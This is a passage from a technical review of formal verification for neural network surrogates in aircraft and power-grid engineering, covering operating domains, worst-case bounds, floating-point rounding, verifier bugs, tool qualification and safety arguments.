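Liu, who works at Collins, proposes using the convex hull of the data instead. In two dimensions, this is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. In general it contains every weighted average of the data points x₁, …, xₙ:

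x = λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1.

All these conditions are linear, and Liu reports that leading verification tools support such sets directly. The approach was effective in case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

A hull can still include impossible combinations of inputs if the relationship between the inputs is curved. Suppose one input is airspeed v, from 0 to 100, and another is a pressure equal to v². The hull contains the halfway point between (0, 0) and (100, 10,000), which is a speed of 50 with a pressure of 5,000, but the real pressure at that speed is 2,500. Dividing the data by speed and using a separate hull for each group would exclude more of these impossible combinations.

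### Real conditions that a hull leaves out

For safety, the more serious risk is that a hull excludes inputs that do occur. If a condition arises once in 5,000 flights, a sample of 1,000 flights misses it 82% of the time. The certificate then covers that condition only if the hull happens to include it. Unusual conditions tend to have extreme input values, so they are more likely than others to lie outside the hull.

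The size of this risk follows from a symmetry argument. A new point lies outside the convex hull of n data points exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1 points. If all the points are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be a corner, so the chance that the new point falls outside equals the average share of the n + 1 points that are corners.

Engineers can estimate the share of new points that the hull would exclude by leaving out each data point and using a small linear program to check whether the hull of the remaining points contains it. With many inputs, this share can be large. Any point with the highest or lowest value of some input lies outside the hull of the others. Among 1,000 points with 216 independent inputs, about 35% have at least one such value, so the hull would exclude at least that share of new points. The share should be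 smaller if the inputs are correlated, and this test would show by how much. The test cannot detect a condition that is entirely missing from the data.

DLR's review also objects that hulls don't account for large gaps in the data inside the boundary and are hard to compute when there are many inputs. DLR's own method instead starts with the full grid of cells and removes a cell only if it is provably impossible or irrelevant to safety, so cells of doubtful relevance stay in.

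The case study is VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft are a few seconds from their closest point, they can collide only if the difference in their altitudes is small, so cells that combine a short time with a large altitude difference are unnecessary. Rules of this kind removed about 60% of the cells. The method then lists the remaining cells that have no data, which engineers can turn into new test scenarios.

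Removing cells this way is safer than fitting a hull because it keeps rare conditions unless they are physically impossible, but it removes far fewer cells. A 60% reduction helps when there are a few million cells but makes no practical difference when there are 10²¹⁶. DLR also allows engineers to remove very unlikely combinations if the authority accepts that the coverage claim is then only probabilistic.

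### Verifying a fuel gauge against its physics

If engineers can write down the equations that determine the sensor readings, they can include them in the proof. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) did this in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* for a network that estimates how much fuel is in an aircraft's tank from nine pressure readings and three acceleration readings. The network produces an estimate in about 6 microseconds, while the statistical method they compared it with took 26 seconds and sometimes failed to produce a good one.

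The physical equations work in the opposite direction to the network, calculating what the 12 sensors should read, plus noise, from the fuel mass, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the outside air pressure. Sidrane and colleagues bounded each curved function in these equations above and below with straight-line pieces. This let them combine the equations and the network in one mixed-integer program, which finds the largest possible difference between the true fuel mass and the network's estimate.

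This solves two of the problems above. Apart from a small excess due to the straight-line pieces, every set of readings in the program comes from some physical state, so impossible combinations of sensor values are not an issue. The program also compares the estimate with the true mass directly, so changes in the model and the physics can cancel, and the three-term inequality is unnecessary.

It also greatly reduces the number of cells. The equations use a table of fuel heights from a computer model of the tank. The table divides the domain by fuel volume, pitch and roll into 7,488 cells. Ten divisions for each of the 12 readings would have given 10¹² cells. The verification took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores, or 0.73 seconds per cell. At the same rate, 100,000 cells would take about 20 hours.

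The largest proved error was about 15%, and most cells had errors of 5% to 10%. Sidrane and colleagues suggest that regulators could look at a plot of the share of the domain that stays within each error level. This plot is more informative than a single worst case. However, it counts all cells equally, even though an aircraft spends far more time in level flight than in a steep bank.

Random testing found errors much smaller than the proved bounds, even with 63,000 samples for each fuel level. To find out why, the team ran the solver's worst input in each cell through the original equations and the network. The resulting errors were almost as large as the bounds, so the bounds were nearly tight, and most of the gap arose because random sampling missed the worst inputs. On a simpler problem, locating a robot from two distance readings, sampling came close to the proved bound. The fuel gauge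 has 12 noise variables instead of two, and random samples rarely push them all in the most harmful direction.

The certificate includes a probability because sensor noise has no absolute limit. Each of the 12 noise variables stays within three standard deviations 99.73% of the time, and all 12 do so 96.81% of the time, so the proof does not cover about one set of readings in 31. If the gauge took a reading every second with independent noise, this would happen about twice a minute. Covering all but one in a million sets of readings would require a range of about 5.4 standard deviations, and the proved error would be larger.

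Multiplications in the equations slow the method down, and Sidrane and colleagues say it can't handle networks with more than a million parameters. The method also needs a reference made of equations. A stress simulation that solves for millions of points in a structure would not fit into such a program.

### Power grids: exact worst cases against 100,000 samples

Power grids are the other sector where researchers have proved limits for neural networks over a whole operating region. Conventional software finds the cheapest safe generation schedule by solving an optimisation problem called optimal power flow. The neural networks are surrogates for that solver, and predict how much each generator should produce from the demand at each point of the grid.

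The power-grid benchmark in the annual verification competition requires only local certificates. According to Ladner and colleagues, each property allows small changes around one demand pattern for which a feasible schedule is known to exist. The benchmark has nine networks with 22 to 402 inputs and includes limits on power balance, line capacity, generators and voltages.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to look for the worst case over an entire region. Within this region, each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They used a simplified, linear version of the power equations and neural networks with three hidden layers of 50 units each. For each grid, they trained five networks and averaged the results. The table compares the largest violation of a generator's limits among 100,000 samples with the worst case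 that a mixed-integer solver found. In the table, a bus is a node of the grid.

| Grid | Loads | Largest in the data (MW) | Worst case from the solver (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 buses | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 buses | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 buses | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 buses | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 buses | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
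| 300 buses | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

For line capacity, the ratio reached 32.7 on the 118-bus grid, where the largest violation in the data was 15.6 megawatts and the solver found one of 510.8 megawatts. Across both kinds of limit, the ratio averaged 6.7. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found no line-capacity violations.

A gap this large would change an engineering decision. An operator who set a safety margin for the 118-bus grid from the data would allow for about 150 megawatts, but some demand patterns in the permitted region need almost 1,000, or 23.5% of the grid's maximum load. The gap is not visible in the mean prediction error, which was below 1% of the generators' range on every grid.

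The ratio rises with the number of loads, as expected with random sampling. If 99 equal loads vary independently between 60% and 100%, their total has a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points around 80%. Almost all of 100,000 samples would have a total between 75% and 85%. The verified region includes a cold evening when every load reaches 95%, but the data would contain nothing like it. Such an evening is realistic because real loads tend to rise and fall together, and independent sampling is a poor way to prepare for it.

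The worst cases lay on the boundary of the region, so Venzke and colleagues recommend training on a wider range than the network will be used on. On three of the grids, narrowing each load's range from 60–100% to 68–92% reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator cannot narrow the range of real demand, however, and would have to widen the training range instead. This is difficult at the upper end because the optimisation problem often had no feasible solution above 100%, which leaves no correct answer to train the network on.

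### How exact the exact results were

Venzke and colleagues describe their results as exact guarantees, but one shortcut weakens this claim. To make the problem smaller, they fixed the state of ReLUs that were always on or always off in the data, which were 56.5% of all ReLUs on average. A ReLU that never switches in 100,000 samples could still switch near a corner of the region where there were no samples, and the worst cases lie on the boundary. Unless separate bounds show that the fixed ReLUs cannot switch, the true worst case could be larger than the solver's figure. The conclusion that sampling underestimates the worst case still holds if running the network on the reported worst inputs reproduces the reported violations, which anyone can check.

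The same study also measured the network's error against the reference itself. The best solution of a linear optimisation problem satisfies a known set of equations and inequalities, so the researchers could add these to the mixed-integer program alongside the network. On the 118-bus grid, a predicted generator setting could differ from the optimal one by as much as 265.7% of that generator's range, while the largest difference in the data was 35.0%. The difference can exceed 100% because nothing keeps the predictions within the generators' limits. The cost of the predicted schedule never differed from the optimum by more than 1.6% of the cost at full load.

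Comparing with the reference takes much more computation. On that grid, the solver needed 25.6 minutes to find these two worst cases, while finding the limit violations took 1.4 minutes on average across all grids. For the two largest grids, the solver did not finish within three hours.

### Larger grids and the full power equations

Real grids run on alternating current, whose equations contain products of voltages and currents. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis had already put mixed-integer solving inside training to reduce worst-case violations. Giraud and colleagues report that this required several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step, and did not scale to large networks. Their own method, the certified training described earlier, avoids this by using CROWN's faster bounds.

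Besides the voltage networks from the earlier comparison of training methods, the researchers tested networks that predict generator settings directly, leaving a conventional solver to work out the rest of the grid's state. This combination always balances supply and demand. It ran 40 to 140 times as fast as full optimisation, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the voltage networks. Because the solver works by repeated approximation, a verifier has no fixed formula for it to analyse. The proofs for the generator-setting networks therefore cover the generators but not the lines between them.

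The next table shows results after certified training, in per-unit measure. For voltage, one unit is the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Generator power, found | Generator power, proved | Voltage, found | Voltage, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.00 | 16.50 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.00 | 4.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

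The generator columns are for the networks that predict generator settings, and the voltage columns are for those that predict voltages. In 5,000 test cases, the generator-setting networks never exceeded a generator's power limits, yet the proven bound on violations is more than one unit on every grid. Software can correct generator settings before anyone uses them, but it can't correct voltages that way because they result from everything else on the grid. Operators usually keep voltages within about 10% of nominal, so a possible violation of 35% is too large to rely on. Giraud and colleagues accept that this bound may have to be reduced before widespread use.

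They also repeated the proofs on smaller and smaller regions around a demand of 80%. For the generator-setting networks, almost all of the proved violation disappeared. For the voltage networks, the proved violation stayed large even in very small regions. When the region shrinks to a single demand pattern, one run of the network gives the exact violation, so anything above that in the proved bound is slack. Much of the bound for the voltage networks therefore probably comes from the verifier's difficulty with the power equations rather than the networks' behaviour.

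Those equations can also amplify small errors. Some lines have so little resistance to alternating current that a voltage error of 0.01 units becomes a current error of about 50, so a network that predicts voltages accurately on average can still give a badly wrong flow on such a line. A single worst-case figure doesn't show how uneven the violations are. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator constraints had proved violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while one generator's was 10.83%.

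### How much of the gap comes from the shape of the region

Giraud and colleagues generated their training and test data with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, to reflect how demand behaves. But they verified the networks over a box in which every load varies independently, which includes patterns where neighbouring towns alternate between full demand and 60% across the grid. Some of the gap between the found and proved violations must come from such patterns, along with slack in the bounds and weaknesses in the search. The published figures do not separate these causes.

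This gives some support to *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, which describes worst-case screening of grid models as too pessimistic. The solver's worst cases in the 2020 study occur at particular demand patterns inside the region, so they are not loose bounds. They may still be pessimistic if those patterns never happen. In that case, the problem is the choice of region, which engineers can change without giving up verification.

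The change would be fairly simple, because the method of Venzke and colleagues accepts any region that linear inequalities can describe, although they only used a box. One could add a rule that neighbouring loads, as percentages of their maximum, never differ by more than 10 points, or that total demand stays between two limits. As with collision avoidance, these rules should come from knowledge of the grid and not just from a hull around past data, because a heatwave or a large factory closing could produce a pattern that no record contains. Running the solver on both the box and the smaller region would then show how many of the 998 megawatts on the 118-bus grid an operator has to plan for.

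## Differences between the verified model and the software that runs

Even a proof that covers a whole operating domain applies to a mathematical function, not to the program that runs in an aircraft or a grid control room. Most verifiers assume that every multiplication and addition gives an exact result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and several other tools that make this assumption. But the program rounds almost every result. It may also store the weights in fewer bits than the network had in training, and add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware.

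### The correction for rounding

Programs usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. This format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0 if the program works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

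For a regression model, a short calculation accounts for all such effects. Let f be the exact network and f̂ the deployed program, and suppose that rounding moves any output in the perturbation set by at most η. The change that matters in service is the change in f̂, which we can split into three parts:

f̂(x′) − f̂(x) = [f̂(x′) − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

The first and last parts are rounding errors of at most η each. The middle part is at most the proved bound B. The deployed model therefore stays within the tolerance τ if

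B + 2η ≤ τ.

If the program's output differs from the verified model's by at most η, the bound on the change in the program's output is the proved bound plus 2η. With a tolerance τ of 5 and a proved bound of 4.97, the certificate still holds for the program if η is 0.01 but not if it is 0.02. If a verifier reports only whether it could prove a tolerance, and not a bound, engineers can give it τ − 2η as the tolerance.

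Other properties need a different correction. A fixed limit on the output and a requirement that a braking distance never be shorter than the reference each involve only one run of the program, so each needs a margin of η. Monotonicity compares two runs, so a program can predict up to 2η more remaining life for a more worn bearing even if the exact network never predicts more.

### Finding a valid η

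Running the model in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic at many test points shows the largest rounding difference at those points, but other inputs may have a larger one. The correction for rounding needs a limit that holds for every input in the set.

Murray calculates such a limit layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most the previous layer's error, multiplied by the most the layer can amplify it, plus the new rounding error. The new rounding error grows with the size and number of the values the layer adds. In Airbus's stress network, each unit in the first hidden layer adds 216 products. By Murray's formula, rounding can change that sum by at most about 0.0013% of the products' combined absolute size in 32 bits, but by up to 11% in the 16-bit format. These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel.

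The formula holds for any order of addition, so engineers do not need to know which order the hardware uses. It assumes standard rounding and no overflow (numbers too large for the format). Murray's method checks for overflow at each layer, but doesn't yet cover specialised accelerators or operations that the hardware fuses.

At the nominal input x, engineers can measure the rounding error instead of using a calculated limit. They run the network at x in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, take the difference between the results, and add the much smaller limit on the 64-bit run's error. The other inputs in the set still need a calculated limit on rounding error.

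Some models, such as those for power grids with very low-resistance lines, amplify rounding errors. Rounding a voltage just above 1 to 16-bit precision can change it by 0.0005, which would change the calculated current on such a line by about 2.4 units.

### False certificates for classifiers

Murray tested whether rounding produces false certificates in practice, using three image classifiers and a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier, and it calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the classifiers.

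The ordinary models had false certificates only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than the standard radii for these models. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the false certificates occurred at larger radii, between 4×10⁻⁴ and 9×10⁻³. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the models' weights to amplify rounding about a million times without affecting the exact-arithmetic certificates. Test accuracy hardly changed; on handwritten digits, it fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. At the standard radii, the search now refuted 24 certificates for digits (0.25%), 204 for pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for small colour photographs (7.9%). These are minimum figures because the search could have missed others.

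Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tampered with a digit classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and gave wrong answers in others, depending on the number format or the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one version was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

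The study then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on five tampered networks. Every configuration caught the easiest case, but all missed the network whose behavior depended on the number format and the hardest of those whose behavior depended on the order of addition. The latter behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so missing it had no practical effect there. The study also proved that bounds from interval arithmetic can fail to contain the deployed output if the program's order of addition is unknown or varies. The bounds are valid if the order is fixed and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same rounding rules.

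These percentages are for classifiers and don't predict failure rates for regression models, because a classifier's answer changes only when rounding pushes it across a decision boundary. Engineers can count the comparable regression certificates, which are those whose proved bound is within 2η of the tolerance.

η still depends on the weights as well as the number format. A supplier could tamper with a stress model in the same way, and accuracy tests on a different computer might not reveal it, but a correctly calculated η would. If two environments give outputs 10 units apart, at least one output is 5 or more units from the exact value, so any η valid for both must be at least 5. Murray's certifier, which includes a limit like η, rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted.

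### What the correction costs

Accounting for 32-bit rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of Murray's six classifiers. On the sixth, which classifies colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run raised it to 33%. Accounting for rounding did not lower the share in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified no inputs.

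Murray attributes the large loss on photographs to the size of the inputs relative to the perturbations. The ratio of input size to perturbation size was 207 for the photographs and 35 for a network of the same design that recognizes handwritten characters, which lost only 1.2 points. If each input of a stress model can vary by 5% of its value, the ratio is about 21, which suggests that 32-bit rounding would use up only a small part of the tolerance.

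Some other tools also account for the network's rounding, but they lose more of their exact-arithmetic results by doing so. ERAN, one such tool, kept between 1.3% and 99.6% of its result, depending on the model, in a comparison that favoured it. Another approach is to translate the network into C and verify the program directly. Murray notes that this has been tried on networks of up to 170,000 parameters, more than twice the size of Airbus's, but that the program verifiers solved few of the cases.

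### Networks compressed to fewer bits

Engineers often compress a network to fit it on a small processor, for example by storing each weight as one of 255 evenly spaced values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.004. An output that is a weighted sum of 165 hidden values of up to 10 each could then change by as much as 6.5, which is more than most stress tolerances allow.

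The simplest way to handle changes to the weights is to verify the compressed network rather than the original, because the compressed network's stored values are known exactly. Compression may also round the hidden values between layers, which turns smooth slopes into small steps. Engineers can include that rounding in η or use a tool that models it. Murray also describes methods that bound the difference between a network and its compressed version over a whole input region. These methods don't account for rounding in the program, so the result still needs a correction for it.

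Compression to whole numbers can make verification easier, because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, provided the total fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues mention an alternative, fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step and has a known limit on its rounding error.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is also a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count the incorrect results in the main track of the 2026 competition.

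| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| ACT | 10 | Image classifiers under realistic distortions |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Benchmark with hidden counterexamples |

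The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had no incorrect results. The counts of incorrect results include missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Agate was the only tool with incorrect results on the bearing-life, taxiing and power-grid regression networks.

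A count of zero errors means only that no other tool exposed one. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties of two vision transformers, a type of image network, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. Its proofs may be correct, but in 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark, and *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these later turned out to be unsound.

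Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated a property only if a small numerical tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't use that result to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the result in very close cases can depend on the software version.

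### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

Catching false proofs directly requires properties that are known to be false but that attacks cannot easily refute. Zhou and colleagues made these by training classifiers to give a wrong answer at a chosen input and resist attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 counterexamples, in 26 networks, that neither an attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each nor a second set of attacks found. In two networks where they measured the distance, the prediction became correct again less than 0.001 from the counterexample on average, which helps explain why the attacks missed it.

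α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all "proved" some of these false properties. The first two failed on the same networks because both used a library that handled one type of layer incorrectly. The library assumed that a layer which averages small patches of an image always moves by a full patch at a time. When this was not so, it gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with an external solver, but the cause remained unknown.

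If two verifiers calculate their bounds with the same code, a bug in that code can affect both, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* used a benchmark of this kind in which every property was false, so a tool could avoid mistakes by never reporting a proof. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties. Five tools proved the same 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 others, while SuperSimple's gradient attack refuted none.

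A simpler check is possible on any network. A verifier calculates a range for each hidden unit, and the unit's values in an actual run must lie within that range, apart from rounding. A value outside the range reveals a bug. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT includes this type of check.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user normally has to trust the whole tool, often including a commercial solver. Some verifiers now also produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

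*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of a proof, a tree that follows the verifier's search. Each branching point splits the problem into cases, and each end point (leaf) contains numbers that show why its case has no counterexample. In the earlier network, y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1, y = 2a when neither ReLU is off. The multiplier 2 is enough to prove that y cannot exceed 2 in that case, because multiplying the known limit a ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2a ≤ 2. The checker confirms the arithmetic at each leaf and checks that the splits cover every case, without doing any searching itself.

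*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) proposes treating the proof checker as trusted code, because it mostly walks through a tree and adds up multiples of known constraints. It also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding in the verifier has made a proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning, although the property may still be true.

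The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, which can increase exponentially with the number of hidden units. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. No method can guarantee short proofs for every network unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is false. Proof size may not be a problem for small networks that predict stress or braking distance and need few splits.

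*TorchLean* (2026) is based on the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its checker recalculates a verifier's bounds step by step and accepts them only if the results match. TorchLean uses the same description of the network to run and verify it, which avoids errors from exporting the model to another format.

Another option is to prove the verifier correct. The certifier in Murray's experiments had such a proof but still issued false certificates, because the proof assumed that the network computes without rounding. Murray's theory covers rounding and has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

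Checkable proofs are not yet standard. The competition does not require them, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

### Qualifying a verifier under DO-330

In aviation, tool qualification is the process of showing that a software tool is reliable enough for a particular use. RTCA's DO-330, published alongside DO-178C in 2011, sets out how to do it. A tool needs qualification if its output replaces or reduces work that DO-178C requires and nobody checks that output by other means. An engineer can therefore use an unqualified verifier to look for faults, but cannot drop a required test just because the verifier reported a proof.

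DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A verifier produces no airborne code, so its worst possible failure is missing an error. If its proofs replace only the tests that it automates, it normally falls under TQL-5. If the proofs also justify skipping another activity, the verifier needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

At TQL-5, the applicant has to state what the tool must do in its intended use and show that the installed version does it. For a neural network verifier, the applicant would have to list the supported layers, number formats and kinds of property, and require the tool to reject anything else. The averaging-layer bug would have violated that requirement. Networks with known answers, including some with hidden counterexamples, would make good qualification tests. TQL-4 also requires evidence of how the developers specified,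 built and tested the tool, which could be hard to assemble for research software that changes every few months. At either level, the applicant must still justify soundness under DO-333.

Checkable proofs could make qualification much easier. If a qualified checker confirms every proof, the verifier should not need qualification, because its output is checked. The applicant would then have to qualify a small program that does simple arithmetic instead of a large one that depends on graphics processors and outside solvers.

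No neural network verifier appears to have been publicly qualified under DO-330. Qualification applies to a specific use in a specific project, so a verifier qualified for one aircraft would not automatically be qualified for the next.

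## Using a certificate in a safety argument

An authority has to accept several claims before a surrogate goes into use, and a proof from a qualified verifier supports only one of them. The others need tests, service data and engineering judgement. A safety argument lists each claim with its evidence, so a reader can see which claims lose support if one piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

### Six claims about one surrogate

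Airbus's network predicts stresses from recorded loads so that the operator can plan inspections for each aircraft separately. The safety argument for using a network like this needs at least six claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a stability certificate adds |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is valid | Sensor error budgets, the stress experts' tolerance, simulation runs at counterexamples | Nothing; the proof takes the requirement as given |
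| The data represent real use | Comparison of training loads with recorded flights | Nothing |
| The predictions are accurate | Simulation runs at fresh test points | Some support, if the change in the true stress near each test point has a known limit |
| The predictions are stable | A verifier's result | Full support, for the inputs it covers |
| The installed program matches the verified model | A limit on rounding error, tests on the target computer | Some support, if the tolerance leaves room for rounding |
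| Operators monitor its use | Range checks on inputs, comparison with inspection findings | A definition of the inputs that the check should accept |

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar list for NASA. It covers networks that have fixed weights and were trained on labelled examples, and it leaves open how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. It also notes that engineers can establish how well a network performs on new inputs only by experiment, because they cannot sample the whole input space. The accuracy claim therefore usually rests on statistics, even when the stability claim has been proved.

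If one claim in a safety argument is wrong, another can become irrelevant even though it is still true. For example, if the requirement assumed that a load sensor could be wrong by at most 5%, but the error can reach 8%, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover some real readings.

### When the gap matters

Three numbers settle the stability claim: the found worst case F, the proved bound B (including the correction for rounding) and the tolerance τ.

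- If B ≤ τ, the model meets the requirement.
- If F > τ, the model fails it.
- If F ≤ τ < B, the case is undecided.

Whether the tolerance falls inside the gap matters more than the size of the gap. With a tolerance of 12, a model with F = 1 and B = 11 passes despite a gap of 10, while a model with F = 11.9 and B = 12.1 is undecided, although its gap is only 0.2. A model may also fail because the requirement is wrong, so engineers should first run the simulation at the failing input.

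Some studies prove a maximum error before a tolerance is set. *Interval-based validation of a nonlinear estimator* (2024) proves a maximum error of 1.7 for a small network that estimates a position from three noisy distances. It leaves the user to decide whether the network is accurate enough for the application or needs retraining. This order is reasonable for exploring a design, but for approval the tolerance should be set first, because otherwise the result may influence the requirement.

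An undecided case has five main remedies.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Can settle the question without changing the model | Solver time, with no guarantee of an answer |
| Retraining | Lowers the proved bound, and perhaps the true worst case | New evidence for the new weights, possibly lower accuracy |
| Narrower operating domain | Removes the conditions where the proof fails | No predictions in those conditions |
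| Added design margin | Makes the existing model usable | More cautious decisions everywhere |
| Run-time check with a fallback | Catches inputs that the proof does not cover | A second system, and some false alarms |

Engineers should usually try more computation before retraining, because it leaves the rest of the safety argument unchanged. Retraining produces a different network, so they have to repeat the accuracy tests, the proof and the checks on the installed program. On Airbus's 500-epoch model, the exact solver settled the last 23 points in about five minutes.

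In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) describes a process in which engineers divide the operating domain into groups of conditions, such as night flight in poor visibility, and measure how often the model's error exceeds a threshold in each. If the worst groups exceed their limit, the engineers must either exclude those conditions from the domain or retrain the model.

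Excluding a condition from the domain doesn't stop an aircraft from meeting it, so this remedy normally also needs a run-time check. In Dalla Corte's example, a network helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway, and ordinary software switches off its advice if, for instance, the ground speed is outside 120 to 160 knots. But range checks like this accept combinations of values that never occurred in training. Dalla Corte's alternative is a second network that recognises unusual inputs, but that network would need a safety argument too.

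If a model runs on the ground, an operator could verify each recorded set of loads as it arrives, since full verification of Airbus's network took about a third of a second per point. If the proof fails, the operator could fall back on the simulation or the standard inspection schedule. This would also avoid relying on certificates at old test points, which rarely cover new inputs.

### Carrying the proved bound as a margin

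Suppose the stress in a panel must not exceed 250 megapascals (MPa). The structural team has allowed 12 MPa for the effect of sensor errors and 6 MPa for the model's own error, so it accepts predictions up to 250 − 12 − 6 = 232 MPa. An attack finds a sensor error that changes the prediction by 9 MPa, and the verifier proves that no sensor error in the specified range changes it by more than 16 MPa. The case is undecided because the largest possible change could be above or below the 12 MPa allowance.

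The team can use the model anyway if it replaces the allowance of 12 with the proved 16. Let x be the measured loads and x′ the true ones, which lie in the perturbation set around x. Then

r(x′) ≤ f(x) + B + E

where r is the reference, B is the proved bound and E limits the model's error at the true loads. With B = 16 and E = 6, the highest acceptable prediction falls from 232 to 228 MPa. A prediction of 230 would have passed under the original allowance, but now the true stress could be as high as 252, so the panel needs an inspection or a run of the simulation.

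If an exact solver later shows that 9 MPa is the true worst case, the limit rises to 235 MPa. The gap changes the decision only for predictions between 228 and 235 MPa. Because E comes from tests, the result is only as certain as those tests, even though B is proven.

The same margin has a much larger effect in a fatigue calculation. Suppose fatigue damage grows with the fifth power of stress. Adding 16 MPa to a predicted stress of 100 MPa then multiplies the damage by 1.16⁵, or about 2.1, while adding 9 MPa multiplies it by about 1.5. A schedule with the larger margin would replace parts after less than half the predicted life, which could cancel the benefit of using the model. For fatigue, it would probably be worth using more computation or retraining the model to reduce the margin.

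### Why a worst-case proof gives no failure rate

Aviation safety targets are often rates, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A stability certificate doesn't give a rate, because it treats all inputs in its set the same regardless of how often they occur, and it doesn't give the probability that the real input lies in the set. A counterexample doesn't give a rate either, because it shows that a violation is possible but not how often violations happen.

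After a successful proof, engineers can still bound the chance of a bad output by adding the chances of everything that the proof leaves out:

P(bad output) ≤ P(input outside the certified set) + P(model error above its limit) + P(hardware or software fault)

Each term on the right needs its own evidence. In the fuel-gauge study by Sidrane and colleagues, about one set of readings in 31 fell outside the proof's noise limits, so the first term alone was about 3%. The real failure rate could be much lower, since many outputs outside the certified set would still be acceptable.

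Dalla Corte starts from test results instead, using the *exceedance rate*, which is the share of test outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold. The threshold must not exceed the operational tolerance. This tolerance comes from regulations if they set one, otherwise from an equivalent conventional system, and if there is none, from engineering judgement that the authority accepts. If the worst failure would be "major", the exceedance rate may be at most 5% minus an allowance ε for worse performance on new data. For a "minor" failure, the limit is 10% minus ε. The estimate of ε has to hold with 99.99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, an ε of one percentage point needs about 50,000 independent test samples, and the limit for a major failure is then 4%.

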